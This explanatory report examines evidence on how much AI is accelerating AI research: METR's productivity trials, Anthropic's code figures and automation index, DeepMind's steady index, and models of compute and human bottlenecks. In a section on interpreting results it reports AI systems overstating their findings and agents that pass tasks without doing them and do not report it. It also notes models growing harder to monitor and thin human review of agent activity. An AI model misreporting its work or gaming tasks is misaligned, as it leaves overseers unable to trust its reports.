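Russell Impagliazzo, a computer scientist in California, expects people to do more of the verifying and explaining, at least for a while. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that a model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which he helped propose about 25 years earlier, and he began helping to organize an independent review. He says in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that researchers used to do both the solving and the less glamorous verifying and explaining. In his view, AI now seems to be taking over most of the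 solving and leaving people the rest "until next year", when AI will have improved again.

Work doesn't always have to wait for people to understand a result. A company can use a proven algorithm that none of its engineers understand, and AI may be able to extend a proof before people have finished studying it. But most claims in software research have no proof. A theorem can't establish that a new learning-rate schedule saves 3% of the computing for a very large model, because the saving depends on how the model behaves in training. Machine-checked proofs therefore remove a bottleneck in inventing algorithms, but the same bottleneck remains in much of the rest of software research.

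### Interpreting and reporting results

Even accurate measurements can lead to a wrong conclusion. If agents run all the learning-rate tests and get every number right, someone still has to judge whether a 3% saving will hold in a model many times larger. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, one agent did the engineering well and then concluded from a few failed attempts that no solution could exist. AI can list possible explanations in seconds, but choosing between them takes either more experiments or a person who has seen similar results before. Peter McCrory, one of the researchers behind the Anthropic employment study, says in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that Claude can produce a broad overview of research in minutes, but that the overview's value depends on the user's expertise in evaluating it.

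AI can draft the learning-rate memo almost instantly, but automating the write-up can remove a check on the work, because a researcher who explains her results to others often notices a missing test or a weak argument. If agents run the experiments and write the memo, the head of the training team may be the first person to think carefully about the results, with less time and less knowledge of the details than the researcher would have had.

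That reader depends on the memo being honest about its weak points. Suppose ten memos claiming savings arrive each week, and each takes half an hour to read. If they reliably mention failed runs and small samples, the reader can finish in five hours and follow up on the doubtful ones. If even a few leave out failed runs, the reader has to check the original records for all ten, because the misleading memos look like the good ones. At four hours each, that takes a working week.

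AI systems overstate their results, as Epoch AI found when it asked models to invent a new training method. The same problem affects reports of security flaws. According to an analysis that KIberblick cites, Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A maintainer who used Claude's ratings to pick out the serious reports would still have to read over 90% of them.

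Dishonest reports are harder to deal with than careless ones. If an agent makes mistakes at random, a reviewer can check a sample of its work and estimate how many errors remain. If it gets a high score without doing the task and does not report this, its work will look better than an honest attempt, so the reviewer has to check what the agent did as well as what it reported. Chan and colleagues add that if AI systems try to hide misbehaviour, it could be hard to tell whether they are becoming safer. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that newer models are also becoming harder to oversee.

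Companies can make checking easier by requiring evidence with every claim. An agent could have to submit code that repeats the experiment and a complete list of its runs, which software compiles so that the agent cannot leave any out. The learning-rate researcher could then pick two runs and repeat them overnight with little work. In the morning she would know whether the numbers were real, but she would still have to decide whether to trust them for the large model.

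## What has been measured inside laboratories and companies

The most reliable way to measure how much AI speeds up a task is to time people on similar tasks with and without AI, choosing at random which tasks they do with it. METR ran such a trial between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced developers of large open-source programs. The developers listed 246 bug fixes, new features and other changes that they would have made anyway, each typically about two hours' work. For each change, METR decided at random whether they could use AI.

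The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer with AI. METR thought the likely causes included how well the developers already knew their code and how often the AI's suggestions needed correcting. The tools of early 2025 and the slowdown measured with them are long out of date, but the mistaken estimates still matter because many of the figures from AI companies are estimates by their own staff.

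### Why METR could not repeat the trial

In August 2025 METR started a second trial with more developers and newer tools. Developers who had also been in the first trial now needed about 18% less time with AI (1.22 times as fast), and newly recruited developers needed about 4% less (1.04 times as fast). METR (2026) gives a range from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group, and from 15% less to 9% more for the second, so AI may have made no difference to either. Some people online presented the result as an 18% productivity boost, but *METR’s developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) points out that METR did not conclude this.

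METR believes that the true speed-up was probably larger. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and that those who did take part could keep some tasks out of the trial. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take four hours without AI. AI cuts five of them to one hour each and makes no difference to the others, so the total falls from 40 hours to 25 and the speed-up is 1.6. If she keeps the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial because she does not want to do them without AI, the trial will find no speed-up.

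METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to work without AI. Some developers now ran several agents at once, which made their time records unreliable. A person who supervises three agents for two hours might record two hours for each task, or six hours in total.

These problems get worse as AI gets better, because the people and tasks that benefit most are the first to leave the trial. METR is redesigning its study, but for now there is no good randomised measurement of what the AI systems of late 2026 do for experienced developers. The alternatives are company records and people's own estimates.

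### Code and self-estimates at Anthropic

Some single tasks show very large speed-ups. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude little more than access to the machines. Claude tried one setting after another until it found the debugging option that was causing the crashes. This took about two hours. Anthropic estimates that it would normally take two to three days, which is 8 to 12 times as long, assuming eight-hour days. The company chose the incident as an example of Claude's success, so the typical speed-up is presumably lower.

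In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before the company released its coding agent in February 2025. Anthropic's leadership puts the share above 90% if scripts and experimental code are included, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

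The two figures don't show whether people now write more or less code themselves. If Claude wrote 80% of eight times as much code, people would be writing 1.6 times as much as in 2024, but only 0.8 times as much if it wrote 90%. Neither share measures the time people spent writing their own code, directing Claude and reading the code it wrote. AI also makes it easy to produce a lot of code that is worth very little. Redwood Research argued in 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably become much less than ten times as productive, and perhaps less than twice as productive.

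Anthropic largely accepts this. It calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. It also says it does not reward staff for writing more lines, so they have no obvious reason to inflate the number.

The 130 people polled in March 2026 were asked more directly about output, and their median estimate was a fourfold gain. The question covered the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of the work that people take on only because AI makes it quick. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, citing METR's finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. It still thinks it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

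METR had already criticised the way Anthropic used such polls. In February 2026 the company published a report arguing, partly on the basis of a staff survey, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. In a May review, METR objected that the survey had too few respondents, too coarse a choice of answers and poorly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

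Anthropic had used the February survey to argue that AI could not yet do very much, and the March poll to argue that it could do a lot. Answers from people who misjudge how much AI helps them are poor evidence for either claim. METR also pointed out that the February argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it automated all of it.

### The R&D Automation Index

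In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype of its R&D Automation Index, a measure that relies less on people's impressions. The index rates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude carries out, using Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous).

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records for July 2026, including Slack messages. It sorted them into a tree with 542 entries, 378 of which are tasks at the finest level of detail. The index weights each task by the staff time it takes. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model rated the task.

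By this measure, AI led 26% of the work (AL4) in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at least collaborative (AL3 or above), and none was fully autonomous.

The roughly 64% at AL3 probably matters more for speed at present than the 26% that has received most of the attention. The index does not measure time saved, so the speed-ups in the table below are assumptions. The last column applies Amdahl's formula to them.

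| Speed-up at AL4 (26% of the work) | Speed-up at AL3 (64%) | Speed-up on the rest (10%) | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 3.5 |

Making AI ten times faster at the work it leads adds very little to the overall speed-up. Doubling the speed-up on collaborative work adds much more, because most of the remaining hours are spent on that work. Moving a task from AL3 to AL4 therefore helps mainly by reducing the time a person spends on it, although the index would record the move even if it saved no time.

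The index has other weaknesses as an estimate of the human-only share. Claude both describes and rates its own contribution, although Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic believes other companies could apply the method to their own data and have a third party validate it. The list of tasks comes from a single month, so it will miss any that AI had already made unnecessary. Weighting tasks by the hours staff now spend on them, instead of the hours they would need without AI, would understate the importance of tasks that AI has nearly taken over.

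Anthropic published figures on oversight at the same time, and people already do only a tiny share of that work. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August. According to Mint, an automated system flags roughly 100,000 records of their activity each week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. This filtering keeps the human effort small however many agents there are, but the figures don't show how many serious cases the automated stages miss.

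### From faster staff to faster progress

A company can estimate the progress multiplier by checking whether its models improve faster than they used to. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, and GPT-5, which came out about a year later, scores 150. Anthropic has its own version of the index, which METR used in its assessment of the company in autumn 2026.

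METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier one, since 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72. AI was already helping a little in the earlier period, so the gain over having no AI at all would be somewhat larger.

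| Measurement at Anthropic | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Speed on one debugging task, compared with a person | 8 to 12 |
| Code merged per engineer, second quarter of 2026 | 8 |
| Output per person, staff estimate in March 2026 | 4 |
| Output per person with the best internal model, staff estimate in October 2026 | 12 |
| Pace of model improvement since October 2025 | 1.9 |
| The same, counting only the part that METR attributes to AI | 1.7 |

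The gain shrinks most between the staff's estimate of their own productivity, 12 times, and the pace of progress, 1.7 times. The staff may be wrong, since they answered the Slack polls behind the figure of 12 with little thought, and METR considers the answers very weak evidence. Or they may be right about their own work, but the laboratory cannot turn all of it into better models because it also needs decisions, experiments and good ideas. A pace of 1.7 would mean that each doubling of staff productivity made progress only about 16% faster if staff were really 12 times as productive, and about 41% faster if they were 3 times as productive. Nobody can tell how much of the gain is lost between the staff's work and the pace of progress until someone measures the staff's uplift properly.

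The two figures also cover different periods. Staff were describing an internal model they had used for a few weeks or months, whereas the pace of 1.9 covers a whole year. According to The Indian Express, the October estimate was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Most of the year's progress therefore came from people working with weaker tools, and some of the newest model's benefit may not yet show in the benchmarks.

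The 1.9 figure is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and that the figure drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, and models may improve faster on these than on other work. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. Overall, METR judges that the pace has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

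Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A disagreement about Anthropic's August report shows how much can depend on unpublished details. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. It concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

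Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them and seldom by contributing on its own, although METR saw signs that this would soon change. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In his summary, one of them was that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

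### A steady pace at Google DeepMind

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

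Google and Anthropic count different things, so it doesn't follow that Google uses AI less. At AL4 a person still makes the request and supervises the work, so Google might well count a change that Claude "led" among the 88%. The other 12% of Google's changes had no human steering, whereas Anthropic rated none of its research and development as fully autonomous. Single code changes are also much smaller than most research tasks, so they are easier to automate from start to finish.

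A person can steer a change by typing one sentence, and a thousand such sentences might take less time than writing a single change by hand. So the 88% can't be used as the human-only share in Amdahl's formula either. That would limit the speed-up to 1.14 times, but it assumes that people do all the work on those changes.

In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The situation may have changed in the few weeks after the October report, or he may have been speaking more loosely than the report did. His statement and the report's could also both be true. If useful ideas became twice as hard to find while AI doubled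 what researchers could produce, progress would continue at the same pace. AI would then be a major factor in that progress, but the index would show no speed-up.

### Whether the gains sustain themselves

AI progress shows *self-sustaining acceleration* if it would keep speeding up even with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. The pace of progress can double without meeting this definition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out the conditions for self-sustaining acceleration and estimates how close AI companies are to meeting them.

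Their basic quantity is algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which doubles when a laboratory can reach the same capabilities with half the training compute. Better algorithms affect the search for further improvements in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they produce more capable AI, which helps with the search. Cunningham and colleagues express each effect as an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

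*e*₁ + *e*₂ × *e*₃ > 1

Here *e*₁ is the direct effect of *A* on yearly improvement, *e*₂ is the effect of *A* on AI capabilities, and *e*₃ is the effect of capabilities on yearly improvement. The total has to exceed 1 because growth is measured as a percentage of *A*, so when *A* is 1% higher, yearly improvement must be more than 1% larger for the growth rate to rise.

If *e*₁ is 0.4, the growth rate would gradually fall without help from AI, because ideas get harder to find. The loop through AI capabilities, *e*₂ × *e*₃, must contribute more than 0.6 to offset this.

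Cunningham and colleagues compare the condition with data by measuring capabilities in points on the Epoch index. They estimate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. The uplift engineers have reported since the launch of coding agents suggests about 9%, which would make the loop about 60% as strong as it needs to be. In the example, the loop would then contribute roughly 0.36, for a total of 0.76, and progress would slow down if the number of people and the amount of computing power stopped growing.

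Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it has the same problems as the self-reported uplift it uses. If the index rose by 16 points while engineers went from reporting no uplift to reporting a fourfold one, reported productivity grew by 9% per point. If engineers had really become only twice as productive, the figure would be 4.4%. It would be 15% if they had become 9.4 times as productive. An engineer's uplift also overstates the gain for research as a whole if the other inputs have not improved as much.

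Cunningham and colleagues published the paper in September, before METR reported the estimate of 12, and already saw ample evidence that the return per point was rising. They do not rule out that it will pass 15% in the near future. Even if it does, it could fall again, because the formula describes only one moment. One possible reason they list is a shortage of human labour, if AI can help with only some parts of the research process.

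### Signs of a human ceiling

A measured speed-up shows that the maximum possible speed-up is at least that large, which limits the share of work that only people can do. If Anthropic's researchers really did their old work 12 times as fast, people could be essential for at most a twelfth of it, or about 8%. If the true gain was fourfold, the limit would be 25%. The rise in the pace of progress gives a much looser limit. If progress was 1.7 times as fast, the human-only share could be as high as 59%, even if only the human steps held the laboratory back.

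Researchers could find out how much higher the ceiling is only by seeing the gains level off while AI kept improving. With a human-only share of 20%, raising the task speed-up from 10 to 20 increases the overall speed-up from 3.6 to 4.2, and raising it to 40 increases it only to 4.5. At Anthropic, staff estimates have instead doubled within a few months, and the return that Cunningham and colleagues calculated has been rising. These increases would be unexpected in a laboratory close to its ceiling, but both depend on people's estimates of their own productivity. Google's steady index looks more like levelling off, but it would look the same if AI had never helped much.

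The evidence is better for individual projects. In 2026 Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Claude ported about 535,000 lines in 11 days with one engineer supervising. Reading the original at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take nearly 19 days, so the engineer cannot have read all of it carefully. If a programmer could port 500 lines a day by hand, the job would have taken 1,070 working days, which makes the speed-up about 97. The steps that only a human did would then account for at most about 1% of those 1,070 days.

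It could be this small because a working program already defined the goal. Someone who wants to know what the Rust version should do in a certain case can run the Zig version. A computer can make the same comparison thousands of times without anyone reading the code, and whenever the results differ, Claude has a precise description of what to fix. In Liang's terms, hardly any of the decisions were novel, because Bun's developers had already spent years deciding which features it should have and how it should handle errors. People designing a new program have no old version to compare it with.

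## Telling human limits apart from limits of compute and waiting

The pace of progress at Anthropic has risen much less than its staff estimate their own productivity has. Slow human steps are only one possible reason. The company may also lack the computing power to test all its new ideas, or it may have to wait months for a training run regardless of who does the work. The overall pace would look the same in each case.

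### Signs of each limit

*Human work* covers every step that waits for a person. *Experiment compute* is the computing power a laboratory uses to test research ideas. It excludes the final training of a released model and the chips that run AI workers, which Tadepalli treats as a separate input. A *fixed-time process* takes about the same time however many people work on it. The main example in AI research is training a large model, which can take three months or more. Extra chips can shorten a training run, but only as long as the work still divides well among them.

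A limit *binds* when relaxing it would speed up the whole and relaxing the others would not.

| Limit | What would relieve it | Sign that it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Human work | More or better staff, or AI that takes over human steps | Reviews pile up while machines stand idle |
| Experiment compute | More chips, or cheaper and better-chosen experiments | Experiments that are ready to run wait in a queue while every chip is busy |
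| Fixed-time processes | Shorter training runs, or improving a model without retraining it | Staff and machines have time to spare, but the next step needs the result of a run |

These signs can mislead. Anthropic's AI agents spend much of their time waiting for people, which suggests a shortage of human attention, but the chips for experiments could be fully busy at the same time. Busy chips are also weak evidence of a compute shortage, because researchers with spare machines will usually find something to run on them. Even a long queue may consist mostly of experiments with little value.

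A more informative test is how much a laboratory would gain from more of each input. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies allocate resources to projects at random, or ask managers how much faster a project would go with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. If twice the staff would speed a project up by 5% and twice the compute by 60%, compute is the main limit. If doubling either one alone would add little but doubling both would nearly double the pace, the project needs staff and compute in roughly fixed proportions.

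### An example with all three limits

Suppose a laboratory has 1,600 hours of researchers' time and 600,000 hours of chip time for experiments each month. Each experiment takes 4 hours of human work and 1,000 hours of chip time, and one in ten leads to an improvement. The researchers have time for 400 experiments a month and the chips could run 600, so the laboratory runs 400, finds 40 improvements and leaves a third of its chips idle. It trains a new model each time it has collected 240 improvements, which takes six months. Training takes another three months, and the next round of ideas needs the new model, so one round takes nine months.

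AI then makes every human step ten times faster. People could now handle 4,000 experiments a month, but the chips can still run only 600. The later rows of the table add two more changes, one after the other.

| Situation | Experiments per month | Improvements per month | Months per model | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 400 | 40 | 6 + 3 = 9 | 1 |
| Human steps ten times faster | 600 | 60 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 1.3 |
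| Also, one experiment in five succeeds | 600 | 120 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 1.8 |
| Also, experiments need half the chip time | 1,200 | 240 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 2.25 |

Suppose AI makes all the human work at a laboratory ten times faster, but models come out only 1.3 times as fast because the laboratory is short of chips and has to wait for training runs. An outsider who knew only those two numbers could put them into Amdahl's formula and wrongly conclude that AI had left about 75% of the work untouched.

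In the third row, better judgement about which experiments to run doubles the number of improvements. Twice as many chips would have done the same, so compute can replace some judgement. Karpathy's agent did this when it tried about 700 changes to find 20 good ones. Before AI, however, extra chips would have been useless, because a third of the existing chips were idle. Better judgement would still have doubled the improvements, since each wasted experiment uses human time as well as chip time.

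Even if the laboratory found all 240 improvements instantly, it would still need three months per model, so the speed-up could not exceed 3 unless the training run became shorter.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour and compute replace each other. They collected 27 observations from between 2014 and 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that time. They estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution, from how much more compute per employee the companies used in response.

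How easily labour can substitute for compute depends on how one counts experiments. When Whitfill and Wu counted raw computing power, they found an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 2.6, which makes the two good substitutes.

They then counted only experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. If a company has a hundred times as much compute for research, but its largest run has also grown a hundredfold, it can run no more of these near-frontier experiments than before. Each one also became more expensive, because the runs grew faster than the price of computing fell. The price of a near-frontier experiment rose even faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. This suggests that they could not replace compute with more researchers. By this count, σ was about −0.1. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate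 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Suppose AI multiplies research labour by 900 while compute stays the same, and the two have equal weight. Research output then rises about 300-fold if the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 2.6, but does not rise at all if σ is zero.

The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had the ratio of research compute to training compute for only one company in one year (one to three, at OpenAI in 2024), and they applied it to every company in every year. As they acknowledge, this assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Being wrong by the same factor every year would not affect the estimates of σ, but changes in the true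 ratio over time could badly distort them. The staff numbers also include people who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

The evidence that compute can easily substitute for labour is particularly fragile. Calculating the price of compute another way lowered the estimate from 2.6 to 0.9, which would make labour and compute complements. Adding the size of training runs to the calculation should have made no difference if raw computing power were the right measure, but it changed the answer completely. The near-frontier estimate stayed around zero or below in all the checks, but it depends more heavily on the assumed ratio. In a 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive.

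### What researchers expect from full automation

Another way to separate human limits from other limits is to imagine that the human limits are gone. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews in which five current or former researchers at leading AI companies considered a company where 30 AI copies replace each employee. Each copy has the employee's skills but thinks 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much research labour. It has enough chips to run the copies, and its compute for experiments keeps growing at the usual rate.

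Most of the five said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said there was already a backlog of experiments. The table gives their estimates as multiples of normal speed. The second column covers AI progress as a whole, over periods that varied between interviews, and the last three cover only the experimental part of a project.

| Researcher | Overall progress | If experiments had no bugs | If experiments were better designed | If experiments were as small as possible |
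|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.5 to 2 | Less than for bugs | More than for bugs |
| 3 | 20 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 | "Massively" faster |
| 5 | 3 to 10 | 1.05 | 1.1 to 1.15 | 1.15 to 1.2 |

All five expected a substantial gain, but one far below 900-fold. With equal weights for labour and compute, speed-ups between 2 and 20 correspond to values of σ between 0.5 and about 0.93, well inside the range that Whitfill and Wu left open. These are guesses by five people whom the interviewers knew through their professional networks, and they date from March 2024, long before AI wrote most of the code at such companies. The disagreement about small experiments is more interesting than the averages because it is close to the central question in the debate over compute.

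### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

Programming time is usually a bigger expense than computing in small experiments, so a laboratory with fast AI programmers could run many more of them. Their value depends on whether the results carry over to large models. One interviewee pointed out that training on human feedback works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a laboratory that tested the method only on small models might have rejected it.

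Chan and colleagues regard this as an open question. The limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But researchers can already use very small models to predict some large-scale results, and more research might improve these predictions.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that compute limits progress less than it seems to. AI systems doing research with plenty of time to think could design more informative experiments and stop the hopeless ones early. They could also work on improvements that need few experiments, such as better tools and instructions for existing models. Whenever algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability with the same chips.

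Forethought gives good historical evidence against the objection that progress depends only on near-frontier experiments, which do not come to need less compute if the frontier keeps moving. Over ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, but algorithms did not improve more slowly. This is weaker evidence against the possibility that having fewer such experiments slows progress somewhat, because the leading companies were hiring quickly, and the additional researchers may have made up for some of the missing experiments.

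Forethought also considers how fast progress could get with unlimited AI labour and fixed compute. A σ of 0.7, taken from American manufacturing, would imply a maximum of about 6 times today's pace. Forethought finds any maximum below 10 implausible and thinks it most likely exceeds 30. The five interviews support this only in part, since just one researcher expected more than a tenfold gain. However, the interviewees were considering workers who were faster and more numerous but no smarter. Forethought cites another survey, in which eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times faster if everyone were as good as the best employee instead of the median one.

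Even so, the essay gives only a 10–40% chance that better software will multiply effective training compute by at least 100,000 within a year without more hardware.

### Waiting for training runs

More efficient algorithms can also shorten the wait for training. If a new method needs half as much computing to reach the same ability, a company can use that gain to train either a more capable model in the usual three months or an equally capable one in six weeks, but not both.

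Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software* (2025) uses this trade-off to estimate the delay after full automation. In its central case, software efficiency has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles if no retraining is needed, and six times if it is. The company uses the extra doubling to halve the length of the training run, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. If one doubling would have been enough without retraining, the company needs two, so the wait matters most when progress would otherwise be fastest.

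The 20% figure assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. A second calculation assumes that runs still take 100 days when AI takes over research. In one of its scenarios, capabilities run away in 5 months without retraining and 16 months with it. If runs have already shrunk to 30 days, this takes 10 months with retraining. The calculations do not determine how far a company can shorten its runs in practice, because this depends on dividing the work among enough chips.

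A company can avoid some of the waiting by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go. Researchers can also develop algorithms for the next model while the current one is training, so a training run delays research only when the next step needs the finished model. The 20% estimate leaves out this overlap.

### Fields with physical experiments

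In much of science, tests happen in a laboratory rather than on a computer. Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for a study they released in September 2026. The scientists reported saving about seven hours a week with AI, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026). But 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

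A growing backlog of hypotheses is what we would expect if experiments were the limit, but the study did not examine whether the hypotheses were good. Mihai Codreanu, one of the study's leaders, suspects that many are worth considering. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the scientists in the study came from online panels, so frequent AI users may be over-represented.

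Among scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the time they save on checking its output. Checking a predicted property of a protein requires an experiment in which somebody makes the protein and tests it. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says that the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

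Codreanu says computational fields can complete the whole cycle digitally but may still run short of computing power. Automating a physical laboratory is harder. James Zou, who builds AI research systems at Stanford, says the experiments machines can do by themselves are mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much more difficult.

Scientists' use of Claude is similarly uneven. IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026) reports that collecting data takes 28.6% of researchers' working time but accounts for only 11.5% of their research sessions with Claude. If AI did everything else instantly but could not help with data collection, the speed-up would be at most 3.5 times by Amdahl's formula. Computer scientists make up 4.3% of the world's researchers but account for almost a third of the research sessions with Anthropic's coding agent.

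A shortage of experiments also makes human judgement more valuable. Annalisa Pawlosky, who works on an AI system for scientists at Google, says in R&D World that the constraint is beginning to shift from running experiments to choosing which ones to run. If a laboratory has a hundred plausible hypotheses and can test ten, doubling the number of good ones among those ten is worth as much as a second laboratory. AI may be making that choice more cautious, since about half of the scientists in the Google and MIT study said it encouraged safer projects in their own work.

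## Whether the human share shrinks fast enough

Human steps hold the speed of research to a fixed limit only while people keep the same share of the work. Anthropic's automation index suggests that this share is falling. If AI keeps taking over tasks, the limit keeps rising, and human steps prevent acceleration only if the limit rises too slowly.

Suppose every project needs its steps in fixed proportions, and people must do half of the work this year, a quarter next year and an eighth the year after. The maximum speed-up then doubles each year, from 2 to 4 to 8, even though AI never does everything. If the human-only share instead falls from 50% to 45% to 42.5%, and on towards 40%, the maximum speed-up never passes 2.5. Tadepalli calculates how fast the share has to fall for progress to keep accelerating, then estimates how fast it has been falling.

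### More tasks and more workers

AI can become more useful to a laboratory by learning to do new tasks or by doing more work on the same chips. Tadepalli calls the first *capability* and defines it as α, the automated share of research tasks. He calls the second *efficiency*, which is the research output per unit of computing power on tasks AI can already do. Efficiency also includes writing better code with the same computing power, because he treats better work on a task like more of it.

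Automating more tasks and making AI more efficient cannot substitute for each other. If AI learns more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same number of AI workers must cover a wider range of work, and output still cannot exceed the combined effort of people and AI. If AI becomes much more efficient but people must still do part of the work, that part limits output.

### The condition for acceleration

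In the model, *A* is the level of AI technology and *R* is research output. Together they determine how much the technology improves:

Improvement in *A* per year = δ × *R*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

The constant δ (delta) only sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and is lower when researchers duplicate more of one another's work. The exponent β (beta) is above zero and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ and β are both 1, each doubling of *A* halves the percentage growth rate unless research output also doubles.

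Better technology also helps the research. With the number of chips and human researchers fixed,

1 − α = *A*^(−μ) and *X* = *X*₀ × *A*^η

Here *X* is the AI workforce, counted in researchers, and *X*₀ is a constant. The exponent μ (mu) measures how fast the human-only share shrinks as technology improves, and η (eta) measures how fast the workforce grows. The human-only share, 1 − α, stays above zero however large *A* becomes, so AI never automates research completely.

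The outcome depends on two numbers, the efficiency returns *r*ₑ and the capability returns *r*꜀:

*r*ₑ = λη/β and *r*꜀ = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

Each time the laboratory's cumulative research effort doubles, the AI workforce doubles *r*ₑ times and the ceiling doubles *r*꜀ times. Progress keeps accelerating only if both numbers are above 1, because the next doubling takes twice as much effort, so the workforce and the ceiling must each more than double. The term 1 − σ appears because automating a task raises the ceiling more when tasks can partly replace one another.

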